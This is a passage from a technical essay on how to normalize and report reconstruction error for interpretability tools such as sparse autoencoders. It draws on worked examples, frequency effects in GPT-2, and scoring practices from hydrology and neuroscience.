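Splitting each group's documents into two halves helps with both problems. Taking the error from one half and the variance from the other makes their noise independent. The correlation between the two halves' log variances then estimates $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, and dividing the slope by it corrects the attenuation. In the example, the correlation would be 0.8, so the corrected slope is 1.

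Franz notes that attenuation matters if the goal is to estimate the slope, but not if it is only to predict the outcome from the measured predictor. The finding that D has more error than expected is therefore safer than the slope estimate, as long as D's variance is measured about as noisily as the other groups' variances.

Variance can also be underestimated in small groups. Computing it around a group's own mean and dividing by the number of activations $n$ gives, on average, $(n-1)/n$ times the true variance. With five independent activations, that is 20% too low, which makes normalized MSE about 25% too high. Rare kinds of input often form the smallest groups, so they can look harder for this reason alone. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in the variance.

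### When variance is part of the difficulty

Group C has twice as much error as A, and the line accounts for the whole difference. C may still be harder than A. Its activations may vary more because its texts contain more information, which a tool with a fixed budget can't fully describe. In that case, the content of the texts would cause the error through variance, and adjusting for variance would remove the effect the researcher wanted to find.

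The test shows only that C has no more error than its variance predicts. Someone who needs reconstructions within a certain distance of the activations should still expect to miss that target more often with C. The line also can't show whether the tool is accurate, because a tool that did equally badly on everything would have no groups off its line.

### Few groups, and the group under test

D's excess error of 4 is measured from a line fitted to the other three groups. Including D would pull the line toward it and reduce the excess to 3.0. The effect is much stronger for a group with unusually high or low variance. If D were on the line and C were 4 above it, fitting the line to all four groups would reduce C's excess to 0.5.

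An unusual group that remains in the fit can distort the line even when the group under test is left out. The next table compares each group's error with the value predicted by a line fitted to the other three groups.

| Group left out | Error predicted by the others | Actual error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.2 | 8 | −3.2 |
| B | 12.4 | 11 | −1.4 |
| C | 21.3 | 16 | −5.3 |
| D | 11.0 | 15 | +4.0 |

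C now looks like the most unusual group, although D is the one that doesn't fit. D's high error makes the line through A, B and D too steep, and the researcher has to extend this line far beyond its data to reach C. The only sign that D is responsible is that the other three groups fall exactly on a line. In real data, every group would scatter somewhat, and four groups would be too few to tell which one was unusual. A researcher should therefore use many more groups, or decide in advance which ones will define the line.

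Adding documents to each group doesn't remove the need for more groups. If B and D each contain 100 documents, and the error varies by 40% from one document to the next, the difference of 4 between them is more than five standard errors. This is strong evidence that D has more error than B, but it doesn't show that D is unusual among groups with a variance of 50, because such groups might typically differ from one another by 3 or 4.

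### Common and rare tokens

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) report that SAEs reconstruct common tokens better than rare ones. They tested publicly available SAEs for GPT-2 small, each trained to reconstruct the residual stream at one layer. According to the announcement, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, each SAE has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text.

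Dooms and Wilhelm tested single tokens (unigrams) by giving the model only the start-of-text marker followed by the token. They plotted the SAE's mean squared error on each token against its frequency in OpenWebText, which was also the source of the training text. Error fell as frequency rose at all three layers shown (5, 8 and 11). The 92,000 most common pairs of tokens (bigrams) showed the same pattern more weakly. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because common bigrams consist of common tokens, which the SAE already reconstructs well.

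They attribute the gradient to memorization. Some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others in the training text, so an SAE lowers its average error most by learning the common ones.

The plots show error without any stated normalization, so a denominator can't have produced the gradient. Dividing every error by the same value wouldn't change the gradient's shape either. The training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, computes explained variance from the overall variance, and on that scale the same gradient would appear as higher scores for common tokens.

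The plots can't show whether rare tokens are also harder relative to the size of their activations. Dooms and Wilhelm control well for position and context, since every unigram comes directly after the opening marker, but they report no control for the length or variance of the activations. The SAE for layer 8 leaves 7.4% of the variance unexplained overall. If that share were the same for every token, and rare tokens lay at a squared distance of 1,500 from the mean and common ones at 1,000, the errors would be 111 and 74. The plot would slope downward even though the SAE did equally well on both in relative terms.

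The little evidence on activation size suggests the opposite. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied a few coordinates with unusually large weights in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. Tokens that were more frequent in the training text tended to have larger values in these coordinates, though the strength of the correlation varied by layer. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, common tokens have the larger activations, and dividing by size would make the gradient steeper. If the two distances in the example were swapped, the error of 111 for rare tokens would be 11.1%, and the error of 74 for common tokens would be 4.9%.

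That is a weak basis for predictions about GPT-2, which has a different architecture. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found a link between frequency and extreme activations in many newer models, but the link concerns the last layer and the words a model is about to predict, not the words it has just read.

The number of active latents is another uncontrolled difference. Dooms and Wilhelm found that common tokens activate fewer latents than rare ones. Reconstructing a token better with fewer latents is what one would expect from memorization. But these SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents, and this penalty creates some error of its own. Take a latent whose direction has length 1 and whose ideal value is $s$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, training chooses the value $z$ that minimizes

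$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

When $s > \lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = s - \lambda/2$. The latent is then too small by $\lambda/2$ and adds $\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error, regardless of $s$. If $k$ latents with perpendicular directions are active, they add $k\lambda^2/4$, so a token that needs more latents has more of this error, however often it appeared in training. The error is also a smaller share of a long activation than of a short one, which can give the line relating error to variance a positive intercept.

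### What would settle it

According to *Tokenized SAEs*, a blog post on the same work, the code and a dataset of common n-grams (short sequences of tokens) are public. The SAEs' weights are also public, so most of the missing measurements would take little compute. The model would process two tokens, the opening marker and a unigram, for each of the roughly 50,000 entries in its vocabulary. Only the opening marker comes before the unigram, so each entry has exactly one activation and no variance of its own. The natural reference is that activation's squared distance from the mean of all the unigram activations, or the variance among tokens of similar frequency.

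A regression of log error on log distance and log frequency would show whether frequency still predicts error among tokens at the same distance. Adding the number of active latents as a predictor would be informative but harder to interpret, since memorization may be why common tokens need fewer latents.

Bigrams that share a last token, such as "of the" and a rare bigram ending in "the", allow a closer match. Dooms and Wilhelm show that a sequence's activations mostly resemble those of its last token alone, so activations should differ less in size within such a pair than between unrelated tokens. If the common bigram still had the lower error, activation size would be a less likely explanation.

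Another option is to repeat the plot with SAEs like those of Gao and colleagues, who also studied layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They scaled each activation to length 1 before computing errors, and their SAEs use a fixed number of active latents. Repeating the plot this way would remove the differences in length and most of the differences in budget.

To check the damage to the model's output, the researcher would need a different measure from the paper's. Dooms and Wilhelm divide the rise in loss by the model's normal loss on the same text. A rise of 0.2 is then 10% on a text with a loss of 2, but only 2.2% on a text with a loss of 9. Predictable text therefore looks harder for the SAE, which is the opposite of the bias in loss recovered. The paper and the blog post also define normalized error differently. The paper divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, whereas the blog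 post, *Tokenized SAEs*, describes it as MSE divided by the activation's length. Taken literally, the second version grows with the scale of the activations.

None of these measurements would show that frequency causes the gradient, since common tokens differ from rare ones in many other ways. Dooms and Wilhelm have some evidence for memorization that doesn't depend on error size. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common unigrams. They also gave SAEs a lookup table with one learned vector per token, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to each reconstruction. These SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality. This suggests that ordinary SAEs spend much of their capacity identifying the current token, but not that they identify common tokens better than rare ones.

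*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a later paper, examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that those responding to only one word and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. If that holds for these SAEs, the gradient at layers 5 to 11 probably depends more on latents that several tokens share than on latents dedicated to single tokens.

The lookup table tests the memorization explanation directly. It starts with part of each token's own activation, however rare the token is, so it should flatten the gradient if memorization is the cause. Another test, which takes more compute, would be to train one SAE on ordinary text and another on text in which common and rare tokens appear equally often. If both SAEs had the same gradient, the cause would have to be something about the tokens' activations, not how often the tokens appeared in training.

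## Choosing a normalization and reporting the result

A researcher who has traced a difficulty gradient to the denominator still has to choose a score to report. Variance, squared length and full effect all measure how much there is to reproduce, but two groups of inputs with the same variance can differ in how much of it a tool with a limited budget could reproduce. Hydrologists and neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did, and both fields tried to judge errors against what is achievable.

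### The same score in hydrology

Hydrologists predict a river's discharge, the volume of water that flows past a gauge, from rainfall and other weather data. They usually score the predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), introduced in 1970:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (q_t - \hat{q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (q_t - \bar{q})^2},$$

where $q_t$ is the observed discharge at time $t$, $\hat{q}_t$ the predicted discharge, and $\bar{q}$ the observed mean. This is FVE, with a single number at each time step in place of an activation.

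Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, argue that a score of 0 means different things on different rivers. The mean is a poor prediction for a river that swells with snowmelt every summer, but a fairly good one for a river that fluctuates around a steady level. On rivers in high mountains, a hydrological model reached NSEs above 0.9 after little more than trying random values for its seven parameters, but predicting the average discharge for each calendar day already gave 0.85.

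Schaefli and Gupta therefore replace the mean in the denominator with the prediction $q^b_t$ of a simple benchmark:

$$\text{benchmark efficiency} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (q_t - \hat{q}_t)^2}{\sum_t (q_t - q^b_t)^2} .$$

For rain-fed rivers, the benchmark multiplies rainfall by the share that reaches the river, delays it by the best-fitting number of days, and smooths it with a moving average. The table shows three cases with the same NSE.

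| River and period | NSE of the model | NSE of the benchmark | Benchmark efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf River, Mississippi, 1948 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Leaf River, Mississippi, 1978 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Rietholzbach, Switzerland, 1987–2000 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The modelers fitted the Leaf River model to data from 1948, so one would expect it to do worse in 1978. The benchmark efficiency drops accordingly, but the NSE doesn't change.

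The result depends on the benchmark. Without the smoothing, the benchmark for 1948 has an NSE of −0.90, and the model's benchmark efficiency rises from 0.72 to 0.93. Schaefli and Gupta ask modelers to explain and justify their choice of benchmark in every study.

Hydrologists have also found that scores for parts of a dataset can mislead. In *The divide and measure nonconformity*, Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) give an example of a model with an NSE of 0.77 on one period and 0.75 on another that includes a flood, but 0.80 on the two together. They also prove that the overall NSE can't be lower than the lowest NSE among the parts.

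In one dry river basin, a model had an NSE above 0.7 for the whole test period but below 0 in four individual years. Klotz and colleagues then divided every year's error by a shared reference, the variance of the training period. This showed that the low scores came largely from the denominator, because discharge had varied so little in those years that the mean was already a good prediction. Another year had an NSE above 0 but was among the worst with the shared reference, probably because a high variance had offset a large error in the NSE. Klotz and colleagues don't consider the shared-reference scores truer than the NSE and recommend looking at several metrics.

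Williams (2025) urged hydrologists to replace the NSE with raw errors, arguing that the NSE mixes up a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. In *Comment on Williams (2025)*, Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) replied that raw errors also mix up the two, and that skill scores are useful for standardized comparisons between models. Both criticisms hold if the error-variance slope is between 0 and 1, because raw error then makes variable rivers look hard and the NSE makes steady ones look hard.

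### Skill against a matched baseline

The benchmark efficiency carries over directly to interpretability tools. If a tool and a baseline reconstruct the same activations, the tool's skill is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE of the tool}}{\text{MSE of the baseline}} = 1 - \frac{\text{FVU of the tool}}{\text{FVU of the baseline}} .$$

The variance cancels, so it can't by itself produce a gradient in skill. FVE is the special case in which the baseline always returns the mean.

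A matched baseline has the same budget as the tool. For an SAE with 64 active latents, an obvious choice is principal component analysis (PCA) with 64 coefficients. A fixed version uses the 64 leading components for every token, while an adaptive version selects 64 components separately for each token, much as an SAE selects its latents.

Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with both versions. The table gives four models' content FVU, which leaves out the direction of largest variance. The skill is calculated from the other two columns.

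| Model | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.33 |

Pythia-70M looks much easier than Pythia-6.9B by content FVU, but its SAE does worse by skill. This is probably because activations in Pythia-70M have only 512 dimensions, so 64 coefficients capture a lot of the variance even with PCA. Activations in Pythia-6.9B have 4,096 dimensions, represented with the same number of coefficients.

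Having the same number of coefficients doesn't make the budgets exactly equal. These SAEs had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, so specifying which latents are active takes about two more bits per latent than specifying which principal components are. PCA coefficients can be negative, which offsets about one of those bits. Fixed PCA is at a larger disadvantage because it uses the same components for every input, so an SAE's skill against it partly reflects being able to use different latents for different inputs.

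Another kind of baseline shows what training the decoder contributes. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarize satellite data for individual 10-meter squares of land. They also trained an SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, but kept its decoder at its random initial directions. On one of two datasets, the ordinary SAEs left an eighth as much variance unexplained as this baseline, a skill of about 0.88. But the baseline gave similar results on tests of how many mapped concepts each latent matched and how finely each latent varied across the landscape. Benson and colleagues conclude that those two properties come from sparsity, and that only the accurate reconstruction comes from a learned decoder.

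*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran similar comparisons with partly frozen SAEs. The best partly frozen SAEs came within 12% to 13% of fully trained SAEs on explained variance and within 1% to 5% on tests that used latents to predict or edit concepts. A high explained variance therefore isn't strong evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

For an NLA, a matched baseline would be another text of about the same length. Bazzani and Mossing's tokens-only reconstructor comes close to this, and their NLA that read 12 positions had a skill of about 0.44 against it.

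Skill also has a denominator, the baseline's error, so if the baseline is nearly perfect on some group, even a small error by the tool makes the skill very negative. The baseline should also have the same training data as the tool. Fitting PCA separately to each group would give the baseline information about which group an input came from, which the tool doesn't have.

### The four groups with a baseline

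The constructed dataset of four text groups shows how a baseline can change the verdict. The PCA errors below are also constructed.

| Group | Variance | Tool's error | Normalized MSE | PCA's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 16 | 0.50 |
| B | 50 | 11 | 0.22 | 22 | 0.50 |
| C | 100 | 16 | 0.16 | 20 | 0.20 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.50 |

Group A looked hardest by normalized MSE, and D had more error than its variance predicted. Neither stands out by skill, because PCA also reconstructs them poorly. It leaves 80% of the variance unexplained in A and 60% in D, as would be expected if their activations varied along many directions. C has the lowest skill despite having the best normalized MSE, because PCA already explains 80% of its variance and the tool adds only 4 percentage points.

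D's extra error and the damage to the model's output are still real. But the baseline suggests that D is also hard for other methods with this budget, so the extra error isn't necessarily due to a flaw in the tool.

C's skill may be low because the tool is doing badly, or because PCA is already close to the best that any method could do with so few coefficients. Training an SAE of the same size on C alone would help show which. If its error were much lower than 16, the original tool would have room to improve.

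### Noise ceilings

A baseline changes the score that counts as zero. Neuroscientists have worked more on the maximum score, because neurons respond differently each time an animal hears the same sound. Even a perfect model of how a neuron responds to sound can't predict this variation, so it can't explain all of the variance. The best possible score is called the noise ceiling.

Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, estimate the ceiling by repeating the sound. Suppose each response is a signal that depends on the sound plus independent noise, and let power mean the variance over time. A single response then has power

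$$P_{\text{single}} = P_{\text{signal}} + P_{\text{noise}} .$$

Averaging $N$ responses leaves the signal unchanged and divides the power of the noise by $N$:

$$P_{\text{average}} = P_{\text{signal}} + \frac{P_{\text{noise}}}{N} .$$

Solving the two equations for the signal gives

$$P_{\text{signal}} = \frac{N\,P_{\text{average}} - P_{\text{single}}}{N - 1} .$$

For example, if single responses have a power of 10 and the average of two has a power of 7, the signal power is 4. No model can explain more than 40% of the variance in a single response, so a model that explains 30% captures three quarters of what can be predicted.

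Sahani and Linden played one-minute sequences of random chords to anesthetized mice and rats, 10 or 20 times each, and recorded from the auditory cortex. They tested models that predict a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the recent sound at each frequency. The models captured no more than 40% of the signal power. Because this denominator already excludes noise, the models' shortcomings account for the remaining 60% or more.

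Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, found a problem with the resulting score, signal power explained (SPE). If $y$ is the recorded response and $\hat{y}$ the prediction,

$$\text{SPE} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(y) - \operatorname{Var}(y - \hat{y})}{P_{\text{signal}}} .$$

SPE has no lower limit, and a more negative value doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. In one of their examples, a neuron's firing rate rises and falls once per second between 9 and 11 spikes per second. Model A predicts two cycles per second between 8 and 12, and model B predicts two cycles per second between 99 and 101. If the recording has no noise, SPE is −4 for A and −1 for B, even though A is never wrong by more than 3 spikes per second and B is always wrong by at least 88. B's constant offset of 90 spikes per second doesn't affect SPE because SPE uses the variance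 of the residuals.

Schoppe and colleagues prefer a normalized correlation, which divides the correlation between prediction and response by the highest correlation possible given the noise. It rarely falls below zero, and it would be 0 for both A and B. But errors in offset and scale don't affect it, so it can't show whether a reconstruction is close to the original.

Dividing by a noise ceiling can also inflate scores when the ceiling is small. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, a brain-imaging study, reports that this pushed some correlations above 1. The researchers therefore set a minimum of 0.3 for the ceiling, which they chose because it made the distribution of correlations closest to normal.

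Language models have no direct equivalent of this noise. A model that reads the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. $P_{\text{average}}$ then equals $P_{\text{single}}$, so the formula counts all the power as signal. The ceiling is 1, and dividing by it changes nothing. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* uses the same ceiling as a stopgap for neurons recorded only once, setting the normalized correlation equal to the raw one.

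Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain unstructured noise. This noise would be identical on every run, so repeating the text can't reveal it. A researcher could run paraphrases of each text and treat whatever changes as noise, but the model may need the exact wording to predict the next token. NLAs have their own randomness because the activation verbalizer samples its descriptions. Running the verbalizer repeatedly on one activation measures how much its descriptions vary, and that variation is part of the tool's error.

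### Splitting the error of sparse autoencoders

The closest thing to a noise ceiling for SAEs may be Engels and colleagues' split of the error into a linear part, which a linear map predicts from the activation, and a nonlinear part. If $b$ is the fitted map, the nonlinear share of the variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \text{SAE}(x) + b\,x\big),$$

which is what remains unexplained after adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction.

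In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this share stayed roughly constant as the SAEs gained latents, provided the number of active latents was fixed, and only the linear error shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE hasn't learned yet are in the linear part, and that making SAEs larger may never remove the nonlinear part. As evidence, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A better method of choosing the active latents cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

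The evidence doesn't support treating the nonlinear error as the part that no SAE could explain. The nonlinear share fell somewhat with SAE size in other layers, and it also fell when more latents were active. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so at least some of it has structure that another method could capture.

The split also depends on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* found that a larger share of the error was nonlinear in SAEs trained only on medical text than in those trained on broad-domain text. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several measures of what SAEs leave unexplained, and it treats the origin of the constant error at large SAE sizes as unresolved.

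Using the nonlinear error as a ceiling could also give a worse tool a higher score. If FVE is divided by one minus the nonlinear part of FVU, an SAE with an FVU of 0.40, all of it nonlinear, gets 0.60/0.60, a perfect score. An SAE with an FVU of 0.20, half of it nonlinear, gets 0.80/0.90, or 89%, despite having half as much error. A ceiling has to be independent of the tool under test, and this one comes from the tool's own error. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts is more useful for diagnosis, because a large linear part suggests that a bigger SAE or different training data might help.

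### Which score for which comparison

The table lists a suggested score for each common comparison, assuming the researcher has already matched the tool, budget and samples as closely as possible. In the last column, "source" means researchers have proposed or used the score for the purpose given. "Inference" means the recommendation follows from the arithmetic of ratios or from another field's experience and still needs testing on interpretability tools.

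| Comparison | Recommended score | Reason | Remaining weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token positions | Error at each position, divided by one shared variance | Some positions have almost no variance of their own | Ranks positions by absolute error | Inference from Klotz and colleagues' shared reference |
| Text domains | Skill against PCA with equally many active coefficients | PCA faces the same variance, spread over the same directions | Low skill can mean a weak tool or a strong baseline | Inference from Schaefli and Gupta's benchmarks |
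| Layers | Content FVU and the rise in the model's loss | The largest direction's share of the variance differs between layers | Content FVU omits a direction that the model may need | Source for content FVU: Delisle and Tan; inference for the pairing |
| Models | Skill against PCA, computed on the content variance | Activations differ in dimension and in how concentrated they are | The same number of coefficients may suit one model better | Inference from Delisle and Tan's PCA results |
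| Fine-tuned copies | FVE with the original model's mean and variance | Changes in the score then come only from changes in error | Doesn't show whether the copy's activations became more alike | Source: Blasi Núñez and colleagues |
| Prompts for one circuit | Absolute gaps summed over prompts, divided by summed absolute effects | Weak prompts can't dominate, and opposite errors can't cancel | Prompt groups with different effects still have different denominators | Source for summing first: Wu and colleagues; inference for absolute values |

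The researcher should also leave massive activations out of the shared variance for positions, and publish each fine-tuned copy's own variance.

The recommendation for domains is the least certain. It suits someone who wants to know where the tool could improve. An auditor deciding how far to trust the reconstructions on medical text learns more from the absolute error and the damage to the model's output, because a tool can have high skill in a domain and still make large errors there.

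### Confidence limits

Any of these ratios will vary with the choice of documents, because both the numerator and the denominator do. A denominator close to zero can make the ratio almost meaningless.

Franz recommends Fieller's method as the general solution. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average numerator and $\bar{x}$ the average denominator, with standard errors $s_y$ and $s_x$ and covariance $s_{xy}$. If $\rho$ is the true ratio, $\bar{y} - \rho\bar{x}$ should be close to zero. The method keeps every value of $\rho$ for which

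$$(\bar{y} - \rho\,\bar{x})^2 \le t^2\left(s_y^2 - 2\rho\,s_{xy} + \rho^2 s_x^2\right),$$

where $t$ is about 1.96 for 95% limits in a large sample. This is a quadratic inequality in $\rho$, and it doesn't always have two finite limits with the accepted values between them.

The table shows three constructed circuits. The standard errors are all 0.12, and the errors in numerator and denominator are independent.

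| Model's average effect | Circuit's average effect | Ratio | Accepted values of the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | Everything except −11.1 to 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Everything |

In the last two rows, the model's estimated effect is only 1.67 standard errors from zero. The true effect could be tiny or have the opposite sign, so the ratio could be very large in either direction. The limits become unbounded exactly when the denominator isn't significantly different from zero at the chosen level.

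On a plot with the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical axis, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. The uncertainty forms an ellipse around that point, and the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse are the limits on the ratio. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, the range between those lines includes a vertical line, whose slope is infinite.

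No method can safely avoid unbounded limits. Franz cites a proof that any method whose limits are always finite can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrary amount. In data from a 2002 study by Pang, Gao and Wu, the denominator of one ratio was only just significant. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods Franz tried all gave less than 10. Dropping ratios with unbounded limits from a table can make the confidence level of the remaining ones arbitrarily low.

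Reconstruction scores are usually safer than circuit scores because their denominator, the variance over many documents, tends to be large compared with its standard error. Franz considers an ordinary bootstrap good enough for 95% limits when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its mean. The researcher resamples whole documents, as for the error-variance slope, and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed ratios of totals. With fewer than about 15 documents, the limits are slightly too narrow. For denominators closer to zero, Hwang's variant bootstraps the standardized difference $\bar{y} - \rho\bar{x}$ instead of the ratio, and its limits can be unbounded, like Fieller's.

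Each draw should keep a document's error and reference together, because their covariance affects the result. Suppose group D's error of 15 and variance of 50 each have a standard error of 5%. If they are independent, the 95% limits for the group's normalized MSE are about 0.26 and 0.34. If their correlation is 0.8, because varied documents also have larger errors, the limits narrow to 0.28 and 0.32. The same applies to skill, because a document that is hard for the tool is often hard for the baseline too.

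Averaging per-document ratios and computing an ordinary standard error from them is riskier. In Franz's simulations with normally distributed data, this method was often biased, and larger samples made its confidence intervals less reliable because they narrowed around the wrong value. The method can work if the denominators are well away from zero and the numerators vary more where the denominators are larger.

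### What to report

Terms such as "explained variance" leave most of these choices open, although stating them takes little space, as a short appendix to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* shows. A complete report of a fidelity score should include:

1. The numerator: what the error measures, whether the researcher rescaled the activations first, and its value for each group.
2. The denominator: the mean or baseline behind it, the data it comes from, whether the groups share it, and its value for each group.
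3. The averaging order: whether the researcher summed over tokens before dividing or averaged separate ratios, with confidence limits based on whole documents.
4. The exclusions: which tokens or prompts the researcher left out, the exact cutoff, how many this removed, and whether the denominator leaves them out too.
5. A second score with a different denominator, or none, such as the rise in the model's loss.

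For group C of the constructed dataset, the report could read: "The squared error was 16, without rescaling, and the variance around the group's own mean was 100. We summed both over tokens before dividing and excluded no tokens. The normalized MSE was 0.16, and the loss rose by 0.04."
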